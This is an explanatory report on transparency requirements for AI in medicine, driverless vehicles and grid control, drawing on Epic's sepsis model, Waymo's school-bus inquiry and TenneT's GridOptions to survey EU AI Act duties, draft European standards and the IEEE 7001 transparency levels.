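# Transparency of AI decision-making in medicine, transport and infrastructure, and the standards proposed for it

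## What transparency means when an AI system's errors can injure people

In artificial intelligence (AI) engineering, transparency means giving people honest, relevant information about how a system works or why it acted, in a form they can use. It matters most in safety-critical systems, whose failure or wrong output can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Hospitals, vehicle fleets and electricity grids now use AI in such systems. The people who need information about it range from a nurse reading an alert to an official investigating a crash, and they need different information at different times.

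### Three systems in service

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals a sepsis prediction model that uses each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A high score triggers an alert. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's count, 731 US hospitals were using the second version in August 2025.

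Before a hospital adopts the sepsis model, it needs to know how well the model performs on patients like its own. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits in four health systems, setting the alert threshold in each to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Only 13% to 26% of the visits the model flagged involved sepsis. The threshold ranged from 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. A nurse on shift needs to know that in the first hour the model gives no reliable score until a complete blood count is back. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases fell into that gap. After a missed case, a reviewer needs to know what the score was, which data had arrived by then and which version was running, since more than 100 organisations still used the original.

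On 9 November 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into 2,895 automated vehicles from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The defect at issue could make a car slow or stop for a school bus and then pass it while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo had recalled the software in December 2025 and said that it had finished updating every affected vehicle that November, but most of the incidents happened later. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations and schools in Atlanta counted six. It also includes Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citation since March.

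Before driverless cars carry passengers, a certifier would want evidence of how the software handles a stopped school bus. A child crossing the road needs to know, in a second or two, whether the car will stay where it is. NHTSA now wants to know what caused the violations, which a count of them cannot show. The software might have failed to detect the stop arm, or it might have detected it but wrongly predicted that the bus was about to leave. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the same problem with earlier driverless cars, whose simple event recorders showed investigators what went wrong but not why.

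The third system, GridOptions, advises the operators of the Dutch high-voltage electricity grid, which is run by TenneT. It proposes ways of switching substations so that no line overloads the next day, but the operators make every decision themselves. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission operator. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) calls it one of the first.

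Anyone deciding whether to install the tool needs to know what it covers, which in the first version was nine controllable substations in one part of the 110-kilovolt grid. An operator planning the next day needs to see how heavily each plan would load the lines each hour, including if one grid element fails. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) says more generally that operators have to understand the assumptions and computation behind a recommendation as well as the recommendation itself. After a blackout, investigators would need the forecasts and grid model used to make the plan. TenneT also found that too much novelty makes plans hard to understand. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues explain in *GridOptions Tool* that operators must understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can apply it, so the first deployment offered them a fixed shortlist instead of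 new plans every day. The developers revised the shortlist about once a month.

### The basic terms

Explainability is the part of transparency that makes a system's decisions understandable to non-experts. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. Traceability is the ability to follow an output back to the inputs, model version and human choices that produced it.

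A system can have some of these properties without the others, as the sepsis model shows. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic's customers can read full details of how its developers built the second version, and outside researchers have published long tables of its results. This is good documentation by ordinary standards, but a nurse cannot learn from it why one patient's score jumped from 12 to 40, or what 40 means. A score of 60, the paper warns, is not a 60% risk of sepsis. A rival product might print a reason beside every score, such as falling blood pressure and a rising heart rate, but come with no account of the patient data behind it or of where it performs poorly. The nurse would then have an explanation for each alert, but no way of knowing that the absence of an alert in the first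 hour is not evidence that a patient is free of sepsis.

Standards bodies and governments disagree on what "transparency" and "explainability" cover. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) reports that the draft of IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, takes transparency to mean that people with a stake in a system receive information, either from the system itself or from those who designed it. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action or decision, and presented in a form and at a level of detail meaningful to the recipient. Under this definition, explainability is the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts.

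Elsewhere the emphasis moves. Winfield and colleagues compare three other accounts:

- the European Commission's expert group on AI combined traceability, explainability and communication;
- the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, stressed people's ability to understand and challenge outcomes;
- a British research council asked that robots not deceive vulnerable users about being machines.

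Putting the maker's name on the door of a driverless taxi would largely satisfy the British principle but would not answer NHTSA's question about school buses. More recently, Meyer-Vitali, Martin Pena and colleagues (2026), in *DIN SPEC 91528:2026-08 Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems*, added causality to the list of things that transparency involves. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, conclude that no universally applicable definition exists. They propose judging an explanation by whether it helps a particular kind of person understand, in a given context and for a given goal. That suits the three systems above better than a single yes or no, but anyone writing a requirement must then specify the kind of person and the goal.

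Honesty is the hardest of the IEEE conditions to judge. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reported that Epic's fact sheet for the first version of the sepsis model gave an accuracy of 76% to 83%, while researchers at the University of Michigan measured 63%. This figure is the chance that the model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it, so 50% is no better than guessing. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis, according to NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute. Yet one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The two sides had defined sepsis differently, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, and Epic's definition relied on billing codes. Dutta and colleagues later found that the second version's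 accuracy on the same 198,494 visits ranged from 85% to 94%, depending on which of three accepted definitions they used. An accuracy figure can therefore be correct under the developer's definition of sepsis and still mislead a hospital that was not told the definition.

### Fitted numbers instead of written rules

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rule, such as one that raises an alert when the temperature is above one value and the heart rate above another. Someone reading the code can find that rule, question it and change it. For a learned model, engineers choose a general form with many adjustable numbers and supply past cases with known outcomes. A fitting program then adjusts the numbers until the model's outputs match those outcomes as closely as it can. Engineers write the fitting program, but what the model does with the next patient depends on the fitted numbers,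 not on a rule that someone wrote.

How far a person can read those numbers depends on the form. The first version of Epic's model was a penalised logistic regression, which in general looks like this:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a fact about the patient and each b is a fitted weight; the penalty discourages large weights. Someone with the list of weights could follow the whole calculation and question its inputs. They could have asked, for example, why antibiotics counted towards the score, since doctors order them when they already suspect an infection. Wong and colleagues name that input among the likely reasons for the model's poor results. But the model was proprietary, so outsiders could not inspect it even though its form was readable.

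The second version uses gradient-boosted trees. Each tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. The fitting program builds one tree, measures the errors that remain, and builds another to reduce them, often repeating this for hundreds of trees, whose numbers it adds together. The sum is hard to interpret even though each question is easy to read, because a laboratory result that sharply raises one patient's score may barely change another's, depending on age, pulse and everything else in the record. Hospitals also fit the model to their own patients (Mass General Brigham in Boston used about 250,000 visits), so the same product calculates scores differently at different hospitals. Neural networks, which most automated vehicles use to interpret camera images, are much harder to understand. They can contain millions or billions of weights, and an individual weight seldom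 corresponds to anything a driver or an engineer could name.

The version that is harder to read predicted better at all four of Wong and colleagues' sites, scoring 82% to 92% on the ranking measure against 65% to 84% for the original. The gain can't be attributed to the trees alone, because Epic had also addressed earlier faults in the method and let each hospital tune the model. Either change could account for much of the gain.

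The first version of GridOptions, by contrast, contained no learned model. It calculates power flows for every permitted arrangement of the substations, assigns penalties to heavy loading and to switching, and searches for the sequences through the day with the lowest total penalty under many different weightings. An engineer can rerun any step, but the search produces so many plans that they are difficult to review, so the tool selects 20 to 30 that differ from one another. Control centres are nevertheless moving towards learned models. Viebahn and colleagues at TenneT list machine learning as a way to speed up later versions, and CAISO's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes a pilot in which the Californian grid operator uses a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, to help process maintenance requests.

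### Reasons for transparency, and its costs

Winfield and colleagues give the usual reasons for transparency. When a system goes wrong, engineers need information from inside it to find the fault. Users have to understand the system well enough to know when to rely on it. And someone must be able to reconstruct a decision before a company or an operator can be held accountable for it.

However, a provider (the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market) may reveal trade secrets to competitors when it discloses data and design. Details of a system's weak points can help someone attack it, which is an obvious worry for a power grid. Disclosing a plausible reason or an impressive accuracy figure may also persuade people to follow wrong advice.

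### What a technical standard is

A technical standard is a document in which a committee sets out how to make, test or describe something, precisely enough for other people to check the result. Following one is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it, although the European Union's AI Act gives some standards a special legal role.

Several kinds of organization write these standards. The IEEE is an international association of engineers with its own standards arm, IEEE SA. ISO and the IEC bring together national standards bodies from around the world and run a joint committee on AI. CEN and CENELEC do similar work for Europe, and their members must adopt each European standard nationally and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. National bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany, also publish their own documents.

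At ISO and the IEC, members first vote on whether to take up a proposal. Experts then write a working draft, and the full committee comments on a later version, the committee draft. National bodies then vote on the text in a public enquiry, during which companies, charities and private citizens can send comments through them. The committee revises the draft, holds a final vote if it needs one, and publishes. The whole process commonly takes three years. CEN and CENELEC also hold an enquiry and then a formal vote. At the IEEE, a working group drafts the text and a wider group of volunteers ballots on it before the standards board approves it. The letter P marks a project still in progress, which is why P7001 became IEEE 7001-2021. Germany's DIN SPEC is a quicker type of document, which interested parties can write without the full consensus that a DIN standard requires. The stage matters to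 anyone relying on the text, because a committee can still rewrite or delete a requirement in a working draft.

Ordinary safety standards deal mainly with physical harm. They set limits and tests, for example for the force of a robot arm striking a person, and they mostly record what competent engineers already do. An ethics standard starts from a human value such as privacy, fairness or honesty. In 2016 BSI published an early one, BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots. It borrows its method from safety engineering. Designers list the ways a robot could do ethical harm, such as by deceiving its user, then assess and reduce each risk.

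The IEEE's series began in the same year, when IEEE SA set up a worldwide programme on ethics in AI and autonomous machines. More than 700 experts contributed to its reports, *Ethically Aligned Design*, and the work led to the IEEE 7000 standards, which cover data privacy, children's data, algorithmic bias and transparency. BS 8611 offers guidance, whereas IEEE 7001 sets requirements, graded in levels for each group of people. Its drafters deliberately set the upper levels beyond current good practice, and some levels required techniques that were still research problems in 2021. An assessor checks whether the property that a level requires is demonstrably present or absent. This makes transparency testable even though it has no physical unit of measurement, but a manual can pass such a check without helping its reader understand the system.

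## Finding the rules and draft standards that apply to a system

Most technical standards are voluntary, so a provider has to work out which law covers its system before it can tell which standards will help it comply. Which law applies depends mainly on where people will use the system, which product-safety law already covers that kind of product, and what the system does. The European Union has the most elaborate rules. Its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets transparency duties for many sectors but treats a hospital alert system, a driverless car and a grid advisory system each differently.

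### A procedure for classifying a system

The Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, and most of the work lies in finding out whether a system is one. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the current wording of the scope and definitions. A provider can take the steps in this order:

1. Identify the market. The Act covers any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever that provider has its offices. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when people use the system's output inside it. For the US and the UK, go to the regulator of the sector.
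2. Identify the provider and the deployer. A company that has a tool built for its own use, and puts it into service under its own name, is both.
3. Look for the product's own safety law in Annex I of the Act. If that law is in Section A, as the medical-device regulation is, the AI Act applies alongside it. If it is in Section B, with the laws on road vehicles, civil aviation and railways, most of the AI Act does not apply.
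4. For a Section A product, ask whether the AI is the product itself or a safety component of it, and whether the product's law calls for an independent body to assess it. The system is high-risk under this route only if both answers are yes.
5. Check Annex III as well. This is a list of sensitive uses, and it includes safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
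6. Find out when the first unit of this type and model went on the EU market, because older systems may escape the new duties.
7. Match each remaining duty to a standard, and check what stage that standard has reached.

Much depends on whether a system counts as a "safety component", a term the EU redefined in July 2026. Under the new wording, a component counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that the provider determines the intended purpose. Systems that serve only convenience, service efficiency or performance optimisation fall outside the definition. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies, even if its provider describes it as an efficiency tool.

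### What Articles 11 to 14 require

Four articles contain most of the Act's transparency duties for high-risk systems, and each serves a different reader.

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation is for the authorities and the notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess products under EU law. Annex IV lists what it must contain, including the system's general logic, main design choices, data and known performance limits. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the 2026 amendment extended this option to "small mid-caps", a new category of firms with fewer than 750 employees.

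Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and the means of human oversight. The instructions must also describe any ability the system has to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider can therefore sell a high-risk system that does not give a reason with each result, provided that deployers can still interpret the result.

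Article 14 requires that the person who supervises the system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or stop the system when necessary. The provider builds some of the measures that support this oversight into the product and may leave others for the deployer to carry out.

None of this information goes to a patient, a passenger or a household. Under Article 86, however, some people affected by a decision can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant impact that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only the high-risk systems in Annex III, excluding those for critical infrastructure. A family therefore cannot use it if an operator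 cuts off their electricity on the advice of a high-risk system, and neither can someone harmed by a medical device that is high-risk only because of Annex I.

### The three systems under EU law

Suppose Epic offered its sepsis model to a Dutch hospital. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device in the EU, and the device regulation requires a notified body to assess most software of this kind. The model would then be high-risk, and Articles 11 to 14 would apply to Epic from August 2028.

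Local tuning complicates this because hospitals fit the second version of the model to their own patients, and a deployer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider, with a provider's duties. Under the Act, a modification is substantial if the original assessment did not cover it and it affects compliance, or if it changes the system's purpose. A hospital that tunes the model within limits that Epic had planned and assessed would remain a deployer, but one that went beyond them could become responsible for the technical documentation of a model it did not design. Under the amendment, the original provider must normally give the new one adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

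A patient whose sepsis the model missed would ordinarily have no right to an explanation under Article 86. An exception is possible if the provider sold the score for deciding whom to treat first. Annex III lists systems for triaging emergency patients, so the score might then fall within both annexes.

Different rules apply to driverless cars because vehicle approval law is in Section B. For products under Section B, the amended Article 2(2) keeps only the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on testing in real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112. The articles on regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test systems under an authority's supervision, apply only once the vehicle rules include the Act's requirements. Articles 11 to 14 and Article 86 do not apply. If Waymo brought its cars to Europe, it would not have to give deployers instructions under Article 13,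 and a pedestrian could not invoke Article 86 after a crash.

The Act instead amends the vehicle and aviation laws. When the Commission writes detailed rules under those laws for AI safety components, it must take the high-risk requirements into account. It need not copy them, and it has no deadline for writing the rules. The 2026 amendment added the same instruction to seven more articles of the civil aviation regulation because the original Act had missed them. Until the Commission acts, what a carmaker must disclose depends on the type-approval rules, including the 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles.

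GridOptions is the hardest of the three to classify. It may not count as AI at all, since its first version searched for good switching plans and contained no learned model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI systems exclude some long-established optimisation methods. But Annex XIV, a list of categories that the EU added in 2026 to organise the work of notified bodies, includes "AI systems based on search and optimisation". A grid company would therefore be unwise to assume that a system falls outside the rules because it doesn't use machine learning.

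The next question is whether the tool, which helps to prevent overloaded lines, is a safety component in the supply of electricity. It is one if a bad plan that the operator did not notice could endanger people. This is true even if the provider describes the tool's purpose as making better use of the grid, and even though operators check each plan and make the decision. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning before the system enters service, and authorities can ask to see it.

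### What the 2026 amendment changed

The original Act would have applied the high-risk duties to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2027. The amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The European Union said it postponed them because standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

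Many systems will stay outside the duties even then. If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date, it may keep selling units of that type and model without complying, so long as the design does not change significantly. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The condition on design changes matters a good deal for software, which companies revise often. A sepsis model that went on sale in July 2028 could remain exempt for years in private hospitals, but a significantly redesigned version would lose the exemption. The amendment does not settle whether refitting the same model to newer patient data counts as a significant change in design.

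Medical devices remain in Section A, so the AI Act still applies to them directly, though some of their makers' duties may be limited. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt rules specifying where it will limit particular duties under the Act because a Section A product law already provides equivalent or better protection. (Orrick's summary puts this deadline in 2028, but the date in the law is 2027.) The duties it can limit include all those in Articles 11 to 14. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further and move medical devices to Section B.

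The amendment has already moved machinery into the same group as vehicles and aircraft, so a factory robot will get its AI requirements through the machinery regulation. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for machinery that reflect the AI Act's high-risk rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For vehicles and aircraft, the Commission only has to take those rules into account.

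### How a standard acquires legal weight

The articles of the Act are broad. From "sufficiently transparent", for instance, an engineer cannot tell what to build or an assessor what to test. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply that detail. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies to write standards on ten topics, including logging, transparency and human oversight. The request has no separate item for technical documentation, whose contents are already set out in Annex IV.

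Once the standards bodies publish a text, the Commission reviews whether it matches the Act. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity arises only after this citation. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show that the provider does not meet them. An annex to each cited standard matches its clauses to the articles of the Act, so a provider can see which requirements the presumption covers.

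Providers may comply without applying the standards, but they must then demonstrate compliance entirely themselves. Some product laws let a manufacturer do its own assessment if it applies harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it also applies harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute "common specifications", that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

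A well-known international standard doesn't necessarily have this effect. ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, is a common basis for certificates, but the Commission considers its goals and definitions inconsistent with the quality system the Act requires. It therefore asked for a new European standard, prEN 18286. The amendment requires the Commission to request standards that would let a company comply with the AI Act and the law covering its product at the same time.

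### Where the transparency drafts stand

JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, is writing the European drafts. Three of them, the parts of prEN 18229, correspond to Articles 12, 13 and 14. The prefix "pr" marks a draft.

Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers logging. The May 2026 draft went to national members for enquiry, and ISS, the Serbian standards body, gives the dates as 28 May to 27 July in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Part 3 covers human oversight. DIN, the German standards body, published that draft on 7 August and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

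No enquiry is visible for Part 2, which covers transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry on an EU-backed standards site, describes its scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for the transparency of AI systems in any sector, but gives no stage or date. A provider preparing for Article 13 can ask its national standards body about Part 2's current status.

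Part numbers in older material can be misleading. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reported in February that part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, while part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. The committee later split part 1. A 2025 article that refers to "prEN 18229-2" is therefore probably about accuracy.

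Alongside these drafts, the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes how AI systems should log events. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that it supplies the technical foundation, while the European part 1 connects the work to the Act. In June 2026 the ISO text was a final draft and the European text was at the enquiry stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) lists a transparency standard that has already been published, EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025, which sets out the kinds of information that different people may need about a system. Providers can use this standard and IEEE 7001 now, though neither gives a presumption of conformity.

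### The dispute over faster drafting

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up work on the standards so that they would be ready by the last quarter of 2026. Under the measures in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft passed its public enquiry, the committee would publish it without a formal vote and deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version.

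CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a law firm's account of the dispute, reports that several committee members objected, warning that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Critics thought that a smaller drafting group and fewer stages weakened the principle on which European standards rest. The affected texts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, on which the experts were already struggling to agree.

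CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary. It said the working groups would still see and comment on each draft, and the enquiry would remain open to every national member and stakeholder.

National members can still stop a draft at the enquiry. The quality-management draft, prEN 18286, failed its enquiry in January 2026. ETUC reported that it fell short on both the number of national members in favour and the count weighted by population, and that it drew 1,288 comments. The critics' case is stronger for a draft that passes. A hospital engineer might point out during the enquiry that a logging requirement misses something important, and the standard could still be published with that gap. The Commission's review would then be the last chance to catch the fault before the Commission cited the standard and providers could rely on it in law.

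Outsiders, including people whom a transparency standard will affect, also find it hard to learn how the committee reaches its decisions and who shapes them. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, took up the Commission's refusal to release the minutes of JTC 21's meetings, which the Commission had justified by citing data protection and copyright. In a later letter, the Ombudsman acknowledged that the Commission had clarified its oversight of the work, but concluded that important issues remained about the transparency of the process.

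The July 2026 amendment gave providers at least 16 more months for Annex III systems, which removed much of the reason for haste. The case for returning to the full procedure is therefore stronger than it was in October 2025, although providers still need finished standards well before the new dates to design products around them.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

Both countries leave most of these questions to each sector's regulator. A single regulator may issue both binding rules and optional advice on the same subject, so the type of document matters as much as which regulator issued it.

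In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces binding law on medical devices, but its guidance documents are not binding. Congress has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device where clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations, so transparency can help determine whether device law applies. NHTSA sets binding vehicle safety standards. Manufacturers certify their own compliance, without the prior approval that European law requires, and NHTSA can investigate and order recalls afterwards. It therefore questioned Waymo about school buses when the cars were already on the road.

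An industry body called NERC writes reliability standards for the electricity grid, and they become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission binds plant owners through regulations and licence conditions. Its regulatory guides describe acceptable ways to comply, but an owner may propose a different one. The Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circulars work similarly.

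Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 and publishes non-binding guidance on software and AI. The government will authorise driverless cars under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act needs detailed regulations before it can work fully, and ministers have aimed for the second half of 2027. Ofgem, the energy regulator, can enforce the conditions in a grid company's licence, but its 2025 guidance on the ethical use of AI creates no new obligations. The Office for Nuclear Regulation enforces site licence conditions at nuclear plants.

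European drafts are also available in Britain. BSI published *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the British edition of the logging draft, on the day the European enquiry opened. A British company can follow the eventual standard as good practice at home, but the standard will give a presumption of conformity only for systems that the EU's Act covers.

The table is current as of December 2026. The voluntary standards it lists are general transparency standards, and a sector may also have voluntary standards on safety.

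| System and market | Binding rule | Voluntary standard | Draft standard | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis model, EU | Medical-device regulation; AI Act Articles 11–14 | EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025 | prEN 18229 parts 1–3 | AI Act duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Driverless car, EU | Vehicle type-approval law; AI Act mostly indirect | IEEE 7001-2021 | prEN 18229 has no direct legal role | No deadline for adding AI Act requirements |
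| Grid adviser, EU | AI Act Articles 11–14, if it is a high-risk safety component | EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025 | prEN 18229 parts 1–3 | 2 December 2027 |
| Factory robot, EU | Machinery regulation, with AI requirements still to come | EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025 | prEN 18229, usable once cited until machinery has its own AI standards | AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| Sepsis model, US | Federal device law, if the software is a device | IEEE 7001-2021 | ISO/IEC 24970 (final draft in June 2026) | In force |
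| Driverless car, US | Federal vehicle safety law and NHTSA standards | IEEE 7001-2021 | ISO/IEC 24970 | In force |
| Grid adviser, US | NERC reliability standards, where they cover the task | IEEE 7001-2021 | ISO/IEC 24970 | In force |
| Sepsis model, UK | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | IEEE 7001-2021 | BS EN 18229-1 | In force |
| Driverless car, UK | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | IEEE 7001-2021 | BS EN 18229-1 | Full operation planned for late 2027 |
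| Grid adviser, UK | Ofgem licence conditions | IEEE 7001-2021 | BS EN 18229-1 | In force |

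## Setting how much transparency each group needs

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent", but someone still has to decide how much a nurse, a patient or an investigator should be able to find out. IEEE 7001-2021, which is free to download, gives providers a scale for setting that amount for each group and a procedure for checking whether the finished system reaches it.

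### The groups and levels in IEEE 7001

The IEEE's standards board approved the text in December 2021, and IEEE (2022) published it the following March. AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022) reproduces its official scope, which ranges from automated vehicles and care robots to medical recommender systems and chatbots. The scope includes systems that learn from data, along with their training data, but excludes the exchange of information between systems. It covers a sepsis alert even though a clinician makes the final decision.

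The standard divides the people who need information into five groups:

- Users need a simple way to understand what the system is doing and why, so that they can predict it and know how far to rely on it.
- The general public and bystanders need to recognise the system as a machine and know what it records about them.
- Safety certifiers need evidence of how the maker tested the system.
- Accident investigators need to trace what happened inside and around the system before something went wrong.
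- Lawyers and expert witnesses need the findings of the investigators and certifiers, and also evidence of how the company manages quality and ethical risk.

Each group has its own scale from 0, for no transparency, to 5. Each level describes a property of the system, its documents or the way its maker developed it, and the assessor decides only whether that property is demonstrably present. The drafters chose five levels as a compromise between having reasonably fine steps and having steps an assessor could tell apart.

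The table gives the levels for users and for accident investigators. The user levels come from *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024), a study of how designers view the standard. They worked from the August 2021 draft and found no significant changes, for their purposes, in the published text. The investigator levels come from a 2021 paper by Winfield and colleagues, which describes the June 2020 draft and shortens the definitions to cover robots only.

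| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no transparency | None |
| 1 | Accessible information, including scenarios and general principles of operation | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's physical actions |
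| 3 | A function that briefly explains the system's most recent activity on request | As level 2, in an open or industry-standard format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | A function that briefly explains the system's activity in a given situation | As level 3, with the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | As level 4, with tools that help investigators visualise the log |

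The 2020 draft described the user levels more concretely. Level 1 was a manual. Level 3 was a "why did you just do that?" function that explains the robot's previous action in displayed or spoken text. Level 4 was a "what would you do if…?" function, which the owner of a care robot might use to ask what the robot would do if she fell. The draft did not define level 5.

The investigators' levels are cumulative, as they are for most groups, so a robot that logs its reasons must also log its inputs and decisions. The users' levels are not cumulative, so a specification has to list each one the system must meet, such as "1 and 3". For example, a designer may offer users an interactive simulation instead of a manual, and a system can reach level 3 without having either.

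Winfield and colleagues give examples of some levels for the remaining groups. For the public, level 1 requires a robot to identify itself as an autonomous system, and level 2 requires information about the data it collects. Certifiers receive a description of the system and its validation at level 2 and a simulation or other high-level model at level 3. Higher levels may add source code, everything needed to repeat the maker's tests and, for a learning system, the make-up and origin of its training data. For lawyers, level 1 requires a quality-management certificate, level 2 an ethical risk assessment, level 3 an ethical governance process, and level 4 complete audit trails for all of these. A high level for one group does not imply a high level for the others.

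### Writing a specification and assessing a product

Before or during design, providers can use the scales to write a System Transparency Specification, which sets the levels the system must reach for each group and gives the reasons. Once the system exists, an assessor can use the scales to carry out a System Transparency Assessment, which records the levels it reaches and the evidence for each.

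Winfield and colleagues illustrate the specification with nextVac, a fictional maker of household robot vacuum cleaners that wants to sell to hospitals, clinics and care homes. The company first visits these places and talks to healthcare staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors. It then writes the transparency specification and an initial product design, assesses the design's ethical risks under the British standard BS 8611, and repeats the cycle until the design is feasible, suits its customers and deals with the risks.

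The resulting specification asks for these levels:

- Users get levels 1 and 2, a full manual and an interactive online guide. The company leaves out levels 3 and 4 because the robot has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds.
- The public gets levels 1 and 2. The robot looks like a machine and shows where its sensors are, and published information explains what it stores, which includes no personal data.
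- Certifiers get level 3, including a simulation of the robot.
- Investigators get level 3, a log that includes high-level decisions. The company considers the reasons for those decisions unnecessary because the robot does not learn.
- Lawyers get level 4, with audit trails for quality management, the ethical risk assessment and ethical governance.

For users and investigators, nextVac has to justify leaving out the higher levels of transparency as well as including the lower ones. This is useful because a buyer or regulator can challenge the reasoning, such as the statement that a robot doesn't need to log the reasons for its actions because it never learns. If the company later adds a learned navigation system, that justification no longer holds and the company has to raise the level.

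The ethical risk assessment connects each level to a possible harm. BS 8611 lists 20 ethical hazards and risks under four headings: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. *RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020) assesses a fictional internet-connected teddy bear with cameras for eyes and a chatbot. The physical hazards included tripping over the toy, and the psychological ones included a child coming to believe that the bear cares for her and parents trusting it too much. Hackers might get access to its images and voice clips. Because the bear kept no event log, nobody could have properly investigated an accident.

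For each hazard, there is a group that could act on it with the right information. Parents can limit a child's attachment to the toy, so their manual has to explain that risk. This explanation is a level 1 measure for users. An investigator can do little without records, so an event recorder was added as a result of the assessment. When Winfield and colleagues later assessed the same bear's transparency, they gave it level 2 for investigators because of that recorder.

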